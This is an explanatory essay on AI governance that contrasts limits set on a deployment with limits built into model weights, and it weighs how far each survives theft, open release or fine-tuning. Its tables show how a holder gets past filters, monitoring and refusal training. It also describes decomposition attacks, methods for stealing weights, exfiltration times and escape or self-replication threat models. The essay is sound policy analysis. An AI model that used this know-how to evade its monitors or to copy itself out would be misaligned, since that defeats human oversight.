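# Limits on an AI deployment and limits on the model itself

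## Model weights, running instances and the demand for bounded AI

Some limits on an AI model apply only to a particular deployment, such as a blocked network connection, a spending cap or an off switch. Others are part of the model itself and stay with it on any computer. The difference matters for AI law because several proposals would allow powerful AI only within limits, and a model is a file that people can copy and run elsewhere without the first kind of limit.

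Suppose a regulator allows a company to run a powerful model for chemistry research on the condition that its servers have no internet connection and the model uses only a fixed amount of computing per day. The company complies, and its engineers can show an inspector that the servers have no network cable and that a program counts the daily computing. Then an employee steals a copy of the model's file, or the company sells one, and a second company loads it onto servers with an ordinary internet connection and no cap on computing. The second company now has the same model, with the same knowledge of chemistry and skill at writing code, but without either limit, because both were set up on the first company's servers, not in the file.

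### What is in the file and what is around it

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. To write a sentence, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and scores each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A holder is anyone who has a usable copy of the weights, lawfully or not.

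An instance is one running copy of a model on particular machines. A company can start thousands of instances from a single file of model weights. An off switch stops instances, and stopping one doesn't affect the others or the file.

A deployment consists of the instance and the software, permissions, tools and users around it. In the chemistry case, cables and firewall settings enforce the network block, and a counter in the program that hands out work enforces the daily cap. The program passes each chemist's question to an instance, adds the computing used to the day's total, and rejects further questions once the total reaches the cap. None of this changes the weights. Limits like these, enforced by an instance's surroundings, are deployment limits. A model-level limit still holds after someone copies the weights to another machine, and it withstands attempts to remove it up to some stated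 amount of effort. For example, a model that never learned any virology lacks that knowledge on every server unless someone trains it further.

Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can filter the answers, keep a log or cut off a customer. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall them afterwards.

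*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains the consequence using two boundaries. The capability boundary is the most capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy. The accessibility boundary determines who may obtain a given level of capability and on what terms. After an open release, access no longer varies with capability, so the capability boundary is the only safety instrument left. This already matters for strong models, because the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, as estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

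A holder can also change what the model does by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing weights further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a holder can use it to teach the same model to stop refusing. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that a worst-case assessment of an open model cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

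Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing its weights. A simple scaffold might run code that the model has written, return any error message to the model and prompt it to try again until the code works. The combined system can finish jobs that the model would have failed with a single answer. So the second company in the chemistry case may end up with a more capable system than the first one ever ran.

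### ControlAI and the "No Unbounded AIs" clause

One prominent demand for "bounded" AI comes from ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), published in October 2024, starts from the assumption that AI poses a risk of human extinction and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. In the first of three phases, countries pass laws and set up institutions that keep anyone from building superintelligence for those 20 years. In the second, international bodies stop the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control. The requirement that AI be bounded and predictable is part of the first phase, along with bans on AI that improves other AI and on systems that can escape their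 environments.

In 2025 ControlAI condensed its demands into short briefs for lawmakers, one for the United States, one for the United Kingdom and one for any country. Each proposes a national regulator that would license the largest models and enforce four prohibitions, which would also apply to models too small to need a licence. One of the four is called "No Unbounded AIs". *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the version for any country, says that AI systems without a safety case "should not be developed or deployed". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. ControlAI describes it more narrowly as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The regulator could punish a breach by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting its AI systems or pursuing the developer criminally.

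The American version has a drafting error in the same clause. ControlAI rules out building or releasing a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, would permit only systems without one. In the British version, ControlAI words the condition correctly and bars systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case.

Despite its name, the clause sets no bound, either as a figure or as a list of things an AI must be unable to do. It requires a good argument, which ControlAI explains is about what the AI will *use*, so a system could have a dangerous capability and still pass. The first company in the chemistry case might argue that its model could perhaps break into other computers but won't, because it isn't connected to any. That argument is reasonable for as long as the model stays where it is, so it depends on nobody taking the file. *A Structured Approach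 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example that states this assumption as an explicit premise that nobody will steal the weights.

Other details of the brief suggest a more demanding requirement. The clause applies to developing a system as well as deploying it, and a model in training has no customers or working permissions yet. An argument for building it would seem to need more than a description of the servers it will eventually run on, although a developer could still make promises about those servers. ControlAI also covers containment in a separate prohibition, on AI that is able to escape its designated environment. If "bounded" meant only "contained", the two prohibitions would largely overlap. However, ControlAI does not require the safety case to still hold for a copy, and the regulator can use its power to delete a system only on the copies it can find.

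### Two meanings of "bounded"

Writers on AI safety have used "bounded" in at least two ways, and neither group seems to have been thinking mainly about the copying of weights.

One meaning of "bounded" is about capability. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, calls an AI system unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out a catastrophe. A harmless system therefore still counts as unbounded if nobody understands it well enough to know it is harmless. The post starts from the writer Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem as dealing with effects of unknown size that nobody can interrupt. Mateusz reasons that if people cannot make unbounded systems safe, they might instead build systems strong enough to be worth having but too weak in certain respects to be a catastrophic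 danger.

The post describes a space with one dimension for each capability, in which some combinations of capabilities are catastrophically dangerous. Mateusz conjectures that below them lies a zone of combinations that would deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence without the danger. Systems in that zone would be lopsided, like AlphaFold, which is very useful to biologists and is not going to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. It is less clear whether general-purpose models can be this lopsided. The post's evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which could answer PhD-level questions but failed to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Newer models have long since overtaken o1. Mateusz acknowledges that this unevenness might not last and lists the zone's existence as an open question.

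One of the worked examples is an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs and tests them on cells or on organoids, small lab-grown models of organs. It should not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate people, and it should lack the computer skills to replicate itself or smuggle itself out. A trusted human or a non-AI system must also check each experiment before it goes ahead. If someone copies the assistant's weights, and the original really was poor at persuasion, the copy will be too, at least until the new holder trains it further. But the weights don't include the person or system that checked the experiments, so the copy can run without that check.

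Mateusz applies the capability meaning of "bounded" to the whole system, including any scaffolding, output filters and human oversight, and not to the weights alone. Scaffolding can expand what a model can do, monitoring its written reasoning can reduce it, and the effects on the world depend on the combination. Mateusz also asks for stronger assurance that people can interrupt a system wherever they are less sure of its limits. That is sensible advice for the company that runs the system, but the company cannot interrupt a copy that someone else is running. One condition in the post does concern the model itself, which must be too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around the measures placed on it.

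The other meaning comes from the study of bounded rationality, or how agents make decisions when time, memory and information are short. Eric Drexler's older proposal for AI services was similar in that each service would do a set task with bounded resources in bounded time. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a June 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, gives a general definition. It treats an agent as bounded relative to a given set of goals if a limit on its knowledge, design, resources or affordances (the actions open to it, such as sending a message) stops it from achieving every one of those goals perfectly, or makes doing so costly. A calculator is effectively unbounded for the sums it supports, but heavily bounded for proving theorems.

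Their examples of hard constraints include a fixed computing budget for each task, a permission system and a ban on external communication. Two of these are close to the conditions in the chemistry case. By this definition, the model on the first company's servers is strictly bounded. The definition is also easy to satisfy. A system can fall well short of an ideal agent and still be extremely dangerous, so a lawmaker would want to know which bounds the developer chose and which harms they prevent.

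Hyland and colleagues' answer to that depends on how the parts of a system fit together. Suppose that some harm requires private information, exposure to instructions from untrusted sources, and a way of communicating with the outside. An assistant that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages has all three, and a malicious web page might induce it to leak secrets. If a designer divides the three functions among separate agents, leaked information has to pass between agents, where software can log, filter or block it. A powerful planner with no authority to act may then be acceptable. They warn that components which each meet their own safety conditions do not necessarily make a safe system. Because they treat safety as a property of how the components are arranged, it does not carry over when someone takes the planner's weights and runs the planner outside that arrangement.

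Some of the bounds in the paper would still hold after the move, such as the narrowness of a component that has only ever learned one task. The paper's chess example helps to distinguish these from bounds that would not. One program looks up positions in a stored table, and another searches ahead from the current position. Extra computing during a game improves only the second program's moves. A compute cap therefore restricts that program, but only until a new owner adds machines. This is consistent with how Hyland and colleagues describe boundedness, as mainly a property of an agentic system relative to a family of goals and environments.

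Regulators have practical reasons to prefer limits of this kind. An inspector can confirm that a cable is missing much more easily than that a model lacks a skill. In a summary in *All Governances Papers*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that a capabilities-based approach is not yet mature enough to support systematic governance, and it turns to factors outside the model, such as its permissions and deployment setting. This is a reasonable way to reduce risk now, but it leaves open what happens when the setting changes.

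A law might respond to the demand for bounded AI by requiring developers to state limits on what a system can do and to show that those limits hold. This can be called a bounded-operation requirement. If limits on the deployment counted, the first company in the chemistry case could comply with a network diagram and a usage log. If the law required a limit on the model's capabilities that remains when the model is copied, the company would have to show what its model cannot do on anyone's servers, with whatever tools and further training a new holder might add. ControlAI's clause can be read either way, so it is unclear which requirement a developer would have to satisfy.

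## What makes a limit belong to the deployment or to the model

A quick way to sort limits is to ask whether they would still hold if someone copied the weights to a machine the developer does not control. In the chemistry case, the missing network cable and the daily cap on computing would not, so they belong to the deployment. If the model had never learned how to make nerve agents, that limit would remain after copying, so it would belong to the model.

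But the test describes an unmodified copy of the model. A definition that a regulator could rely on also has to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra hardware.

### A formal definition

Let W be the weights and E the environment in which someone runs them, including the hardware, software, tools, permissions and people around the model. Let R(W, E) be the risk of some specified harm, for example the probability that it happens within a year, and let r be the highest risk the regulator accepts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% as an example of such a threshold for a catastrophe.

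With a deployment limit, the risk is acceptable in one environment, E₀, which is the one the developer built:

R(W, E₀) ≤ r

A model-level limit has to hold whatever the holder does. Let B be the holder's budget, counting money, computing, data, skill and time. Let m be any change that the holder can make to the weights within that budget, including no change at all. Then:

R(m(W), E) ≤ r for every environment E and every modification m within budget B

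Any limit that meets this condition also makes the developer's own deployment acceptable, because E₀ is one of the environments and leaving the weights unchanged is one of the modifications. A limit can make that deployment acceptable without meeting the condition, as in the chemistry case.

Taken literally, "every environment" is too strict, because a laboratory full of weapons scientists is dangerous with or without a language model. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only realistic settings. Another solution is to consider only the risk that the model adds, and to count spending on tools and hardware, as well as training, against the holder's budget.

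The budget matters even more. A holder with a larger budget can do everything that a holder with a smaller one can, so the worst-case risk never falls as B grows. If B is zero, the holder can only run the file as it is, and a refusal that an afternoon of fine-tuning would remove still counts as a model-level limit. If B is large enough to train a dangerous model from scratch, the holder can overwrite every number in the file, and no limit remains. A developer's statement that its model "cannot" do something therefore means little unless the developer says how much effort it assumes.

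How much a limit hinders someone who steals the model depends on the cost of removing the limit compared with the cost of the alternatives. Suppose training a new model with some dangerous ability would cost $50 million. If a thief could restore that ability in a stolen model for $5,000, the limit would barely slow the thief down. If restoring it cost $40 million, using the stolen model would save the thief only a fifth of the cost of training a new one.

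Researchers sometimes state a budget. Christ Church, Oxford describes a project that filtered biological-threat material out of a model's training data and found that the model could resist later training on up to 25,000 papers about such topics. The number of papers covers only one part of a holder's budget, but a regulator can learn much more from it than from the word "cannot".

### Eleven limits and the copy test

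The table applies the copy test to some common limits, assuming at first that the new holder has not changed the weights.

| Limit | Does it hold for an unmodified copy? | How a holder gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Network block | No | Connects the new machine to the internet |
| Daily cap on computing | No | Leaves out the program that counts |
| Off switch | No | Runs the copy on machines the switch does not reach |
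| Separate filter on questions or answers | No | Runs the model without the filter |
| Logging and account suspension | No | Runs the model privately |
| Human approval of each action | No | Lets software approve the actions |
| Steering by the server's software, which adjusts the model's internal calculations as it runs | No | Uses ordinary software |
| Refusal training | Yes | Fine-tunes the model cheaply |
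| Knowledge the model never learned | Yes | Trains it on the missing material or adds a search tool |
| Knowledge the developer erased after training | Yes | Trains the model further, which often restores the knowledge easily |
| Encryption of the weights | Yes, in that the copy will not run | Obtains the key or the decrypted weights |

Refusal training would satisfy a law that required only that a limit be "in the model", even if a moderately skilled person with a copy of the model could remove the training in a day.

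Missing knowledge can take more work to restore by training, but the holder may not need to train the model, because a search tool lets it look up what it never learned. A search tool can find a published genetic sequence, but the knack of getting a difficult experiment to work may not be written down anywhere. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge and also withholds web search has limited both the model and the deployment, but only the limit on the model carries over to a stolen copy.

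Encryption is an odd case because anyone can copy the file of encrypted weights, but no one can use it without a key. The protection depends on the key and on whatever hardware releases it, both of which are outside the file. If someone decrypts the weights once, every copy of the decrypted version runs without the key.

Another way to sort limits is by when developers apply them. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, has one layer for the choice of training data, one for changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and one for guardrails around the finished system. It recommends combining all three because each fails in different ways. A copy of the model keeps the effects of controls on data and weights, but not the guardrails or any adjustments the server makes to internal representations while the model is running. A sound three-layer defence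 may therefore be much weaker if someone steals the model, and testing the complete system would not show how much weaker.

### Inability and control arguments in safety cases

A developer writing a safety case has to decide which of the two formal claims to defend. Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument the developer could use. In an inability argument, the developer shows that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. In a control argument, the developer shows that the system could not cause one given the measures around it. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe from an infant who can't walk, wherever the infant is, but it is safe from an adult in jail only as long as the jail holds him.

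An inability argument begins with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list ways in which users or the AI itself could do serious harm if nothing restricted them, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for detailed instructions for a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the team designs a proxy task, a safer task that any system capable of the real thing could also do. One of the paper's examples is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do the task, ideally on human demonstrations, and tests it again. The fine-tuning guards against concluding that a model lacks an ability when it is only withholding it.

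The amount of fine-tuning in such a test is effectively the budget B. If the evaluators spend a day on it, their result is weak evidence about what a holder with a research staff and six months could do. Clymer and colleagues also list ways in which fine-tuning could miss an ability the model already has. The demonstrations might be too few or too similar, the training might fail for technical reasons, or the ability might depend on a method that the demonstrators didn't use. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training.

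For a control argument, the red team does much the same with the restrictions in place. It might try to get a harmful answer past a second model that monitors the first. But a control argument also includes the premise that the weights are secure. Clymer and colleagues attach the same premise to trustworthiness arguments, in which a system could do harm but reliably behaves well.

They give an example of how one rule can combine both kinds of limit. In 2023, Anthropic committed to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. They reason that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough. The first condition is about the model and is enough without any security measures. If the model doesn't meet it, this reasoning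 relies on the deployment instead, which needs both security and monitoring.

Even an inability argument can depend on secure weights, because models can gain abilities after release through further training or better scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for this and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous, which is possible only if nobody else has the weights. Otherwise, and always for an open release, the developer has to show a wide margin of safety from the start, for example that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task.

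Such margins shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues say that tests for dangerous capabilities can be strong evidence but will not scale well, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In March 2024, they wrote that AI systems seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any plausible environment. They expected that, as this changed, developers would rely on arguments from control and then on arguments from trustworthiness. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so developers have more reason to use those arguments, but neither covers a stolen copy of a model.

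*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from January 2026, makes a similar distinction between types of claim. A claim about limited capability is "control-based" if it depends on design choices outside the model, such as cutting off the internet, allowing only approved tools or preventing the AI from operating industrial equipment directly. It is "intrinsic" if it depends on the model itself, for example on knowledge the model lacks or refusals it learned in training. If a filter or other software around the model produces the refusal instead, the claim is control-based.

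The scheme helps work out what an inspector should examine, but it doesn't account for a holder's budget. It describes intrinsic properties as making unsafe actions inherently infeasible, which is far too strong for refusals that a holder can train away. It also treats a system's lack of lasting goals and inability to start tasks without human instruction as intrinsic. But a simple program can give a model a goal, feed its output back to it and tell it to continue, so these limits may disappear without any change to the weights.

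The labels can mislead when knowledge has been erased from a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* treats limits on a model's knowledge as intrinsic. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, among control measures, and in their version the developer continuously checks that the knowledge has not returned. A stolen copy would still lack the knowledge at first, but nobody would be checking whether it had returned.

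### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that limits in the model can prevent much misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they mainly argue that a model usually lacks the information it needs to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Their first example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including emails for honest marketers.

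Biological weapons pose a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the harder steps are obtaining materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps also come up in ordinary synthetic biology. They also cite research on social media that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

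*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) discusses a way to exploit this deliberately, called a decomposition attack, in which someone breaks a plainly harmful question into several ordinary technical ones. A model might refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid the immune system, but it has less reason to refuse a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

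Engineers in other fields have long judged safety for the setting in which a system is used. A self-driving car is safe or unsafe for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with upstream safety, the study of what a general-purpose model might do, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, across all its possible uses.

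Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Unlike the developer's own output filters, these defences still work after someone steals the model. A scanner on the victim's mail server can catch a phishing email whether the developer's instance, a stolen copy or a person wrote it. In the formal notation, such defences reduce the risk in many environments at once. A regulator who considered only deployment limits and model-level limits would overlook them, because they are neither.

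They allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to make it without knowing the context. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nudity, which they consider a worthwhile sacrifice, unlike refusing to write any emails.

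Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points but rejected the general rule. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that finding the best place for each takes skill and careful thought. He considered blanket statements in either direction unhelpful.

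In the formal definition, the risk R(W, E) depends on both the weights and the environment. The phishing example keeps the model the same and changes the environment, and the risk changes. Replacing a strong model with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the same environment would also change the risk, so the two examples don't contradict each other.

The argument about missing context is also stronger against some model-level limits than others. It applies to refusals, because a model with too little information about a request will often be wrong about whether to refuse it. It doesn't apply to a lack of ability. A model with almost no knowledge of virology can't help a terrorist with virology, whatever the context, but it can't help a vaccine researcher either. Narayanan and Kapoor think this loss to legitimate users is usually too great. In their example, a model that could never assist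 a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A developer might reply that one narrow area of knowledge can be worth giving up, as with nudity in an image generator.

### Scaffolding and extra computation

Both positions have to account for the fact that a model's abilities can grow while its weights stay the same. One cause is extra computation when the model runs. Suppose that a model succeeds at breaking into a certain type of computer in a fraction p of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then:

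1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts and above 99% in 500. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is only about 0.05%.

In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so repetition helps less than the formula suggests. Scaffolding can more than make up for this because it lets later attempts build on earlier ones. Clymer and colleagues note that new kinds of scaffolding, in which they include prompting a model to reason in steps, have already substantially increased what language models can do. They doubt that a red team will find the best scaffold for any given task.

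This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, because no single figure describes a model's risk apart from its environment. A developer that tested the model above with one attempt per computer might conclude that it was harmless. That conclusion may be correct for E₀ if the developer's servers allow only one attempt, but someone who steals the weights can make 500 attempts.

O'Keefe's view also has some support. Repetition and scaffolding amplify an ability the model already has, at least in part, and the weights determine how strong that ability is. At a success rate of one in a million, an attacker needs roughly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding, compared with 69 attempts at 1%. A model-level limit can be useful by keeping the success rate very low, but the developer has to measure that rate with many attempts and good tools.

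The developer also has to consider when those attempts might happen. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window, a fixed period after which regulators reassess the system. A stolen or published file has no such window, and its holder can combine it with scaffolding written years later. A model-level claim therefore needs either a stated period or a margin wide enough to cover tools that do not exist yet.

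### Physical and biological containment in the 1970s

Biologists dealt with a similar division when they wrote the first safety rules for recombinant DNA. Researchers using this technique join DNA from different sources and insert it into a host cell, often a bacterium, which copies it. Some scientists feared that a bacterium with dangerous new genes could escape and spread. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended matching the physical and biological containment of each experiment to its supposed risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this recommendation in June 1976.

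Physical containment applied to the laboratory. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels. P1 required only standard good practice. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building, to make accidental escape progressively less likely. P4 required an isolated facility built for maximum containment.

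Biological containment applied to the organism. The guidelines set three levels for the usual host, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K12. EK1 used the ordinary strain, which does not normally colonize the human gut, with carriers for the new DNA that were unlikely to spread it. EK2 required genetic changes that made the host or the carrier much less able to survive outside the laboratory, for example by making the bacterium dependent on special nutrients or sensitive to bile salts. EK3 required the same properties as EK2, confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

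The EK2 level had a numerical test. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the guidelines, sets the limit at one in 100 million (10⁻⁸). When the carrier is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, no more than that fraction of host cells may keep the inserted DNA going, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism. Researchers measure this in laboratory conditions designed to represent the natural environment. This is close in form to a model-level limit, with the escape rate as R, 10⁻⁸ as r, and the test conditions in place of "every environment". Singer describes the physical levels by their equipment and procedures and gives no comparable rate.

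Better containment of one type could partly make up for less of the other. For experiments with a mixture of DNA fragments from primates, researchers could use a P3 laboratory with an EK3 organism, or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 organism. Only the second option was available in January 1977, because nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. Mixed DNA from birds required P3 and EK2. If researchers first isolated a fragment to 99% purity and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could use P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1 instead.

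The trade makes sense because an outbreak would require two events. The organism would have to get out of the laboratory and then survive outside it. If the events are independent, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, and making either one ten times less likely has the same effect. There is a rough equivalent for AI. If q is the probability that the weights get out, the overall risk is at most:

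(1 − q) × R(W, E₀) + q × (the highest R(m(W), E) within the holder's budget)

Good security reduces q, and a model-level limit reduces the risk after a leak. While q is small, a developer can make up for a weak model-level limit with stronger security. In an open release, q is 1, so the first term is zero and limits on the developer's own servers do nothing to reduce the risk.

The guidelines did not allow this kind of trade for some experiments, which they banned for the time being. These included deliberately transferring genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum toxin. Singer acknowledges that a P4 laboratory and a high level of biological containment could arguably have contained the results, but the NIH still barred the work because the consequences would be so severe if containment failed.

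One important difference between weakened bacteria and limited AI models is that the danger from the bacteria in the 1970s was mainly an accident. The later edition of the guidelines requires data on how stable the weakening traits are, and separate approval for modified versions of an approved system. That is a reasonable way to deal with mutation and with researchers who report their changes, but it would do little against someone who deliberately moved the inserted genes into a hardier strain. That person is the closer equivalent of a thief who fine-tunes stolen weights. An escape rate of one in 100 million describes the risk when almost no effort goes into defeating the weakening.

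The two forms of containment also differed in which laboratories they covered. The original guidelines were binding only on NIH-supported research, although other federal agencies soon began to adopt them. A private laboratory outside the rules did not have to install safety cabinets or lower its air pressure. But if it used one of the weakened strains, the bacteria were as unlikely to survive an escape as those in a laboratory that followed the guidelines.

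## What deployment limits still guarantee after theft, publication, sale or relocation

A developer's deployment limits have no direct effect on a copy of the model that somebody else runs. The new holder may still set up similar limits, either by choice or because a court orders it to. A buyer who plans to run the same service has some reason to keep the old filters, while a thief has almost none.

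The table covers six common limits and four ways weights reach other machines. Each entry describes the copy on the new machines. Any instances the developer still runs keep all their limits.

| Limit | Theft | Open release | Sale or licence to another host | Move by the same owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and rate caps | Gone; only the thief's hardware limits use | Gone; only each user's hardware limits use | Hold if the new host sets them | Hold if the owner sets them again |
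| Network isolation | Gone | Gone | Holds if the new host builds it | Holds if the owner rebuilds it at the new site |
| Access permissions | Gone | Gone; anyone can run the model | The new host decides who has access | Usually move with the software, but the new site's staff may gain access |
| Input and output filters | Gone | Gone | Can move with the software; the new host can turn them off | Usually move with the software |
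| Monitoring | Gone | Gone | The new host can monitor; the seller can only if the contract allows it | Continues if the owner reconnects it |
| Shutdown | Gone | Gone | The new host can shut the model down; the seller usually can't | Works if the switch reaches the new machines |

For a sale or a move, most entries depend on what someone does at the new site, so an inspector who approved the old deployment knows little about the new one.

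### Theft by outsiders and insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers could steal a model's weights, based on known attacks and interviews with more than 30 experts. Attackers might exploit a flaw in the company's software, guess a password, tap a cable, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. They might also find an extra copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that anyone can buy and that gives its owner remote control of a device.

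The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Deployment limits do little about insiders, because a rate cap and an output filter restrict the model and its users, but not an engineer whose job includes moving the weights between servers.

A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. According to RAND, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations). The architecture contains much less information than the weights, so it is harder to keep secret, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini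 Ultra.

By then, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, according to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

A more recent case involved Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered a first break-in on 6 October 2026. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program on them, gaining access to more customer data. Fireworks published an updated notice on 9 November.

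In its first notice, the company reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. By November that had changed. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a news report in Chinese, the intruders had accessed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, also in Chinese, mentions a few customers' secrets and fragments of datasets, but describes the weights as unfinished. Unfinished weights could be a version saved partway through training, which is a working model, though perhaps weaker than the customer wanted. Incomplete weights could instead be a fragment of a file, which might not run at all.

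The intruders' main aim seems to have been LLMjacking, in which criminals steal the credentials for an AI service and resell access to it. 林 cites research by Google and its security firm Mandiant that found fraudulent charges of up to $100,000 in a day. LLMjacking leaves the model on the provider's servers, so the provider's filters still apply, its logs still record the use, and it can cut the thieves off by cancelling the credentials. Fireworks cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, restricted network paths, removed unnecessary privileges and, 杨 reports, moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. These measures make another theft less likely, but they can't retrieve any weights that the intruders copied in October.

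### How a cap on outgoing data protects the weights

One deployment limit is especially useful against theft because the weights of a leading model take up a lot of space. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026). There is no reason to steal Kimi K3, since anyone can download it, but its size makes it a useful example.

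Suppose that a company keeps a secret model of the same size and stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. The file is then 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. If N is the number of weights, b the number of bits for each, and c the number of bits per second that can leave the building, the time needed to copy the model out is:

t = N × b / c

At 1 gigabit per second, transferring 11.2 trillion bits takes 11,200 seconds, or about three hours. An intruder could start after the security staff have gone home and finish well before morning. A lower bandwidth cap would make the same transfer take much longer.

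| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 3.5 years |

A cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 20,000 words of English per second, enough for a server to answer many users. An intruder using the entire allowance would need 130 days to copy the model, but this would block the answers to users, and someone would notice. If the intruder used only 1% of the allowance to stay hidden, copying the model would take about 35 years.

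The calculation depends on where the company applies the cap. Suppose it has 100 servers, each with a full copy of the weights and its own cap of 1 megabit per second. An intruder who controls all of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and have the whole model in 31 hours. A single cap on the company's total output would prevent this, but a large service may send out too much text for that to be practical. If a billion users each receive 5,000 words a week, the service sends out about 30 terabytes of text a week, enough for more than 20 copies of the file.

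This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. A cap is easier to defend on a few well-separated servers than on a worldwide service that runs from hundreds of places.

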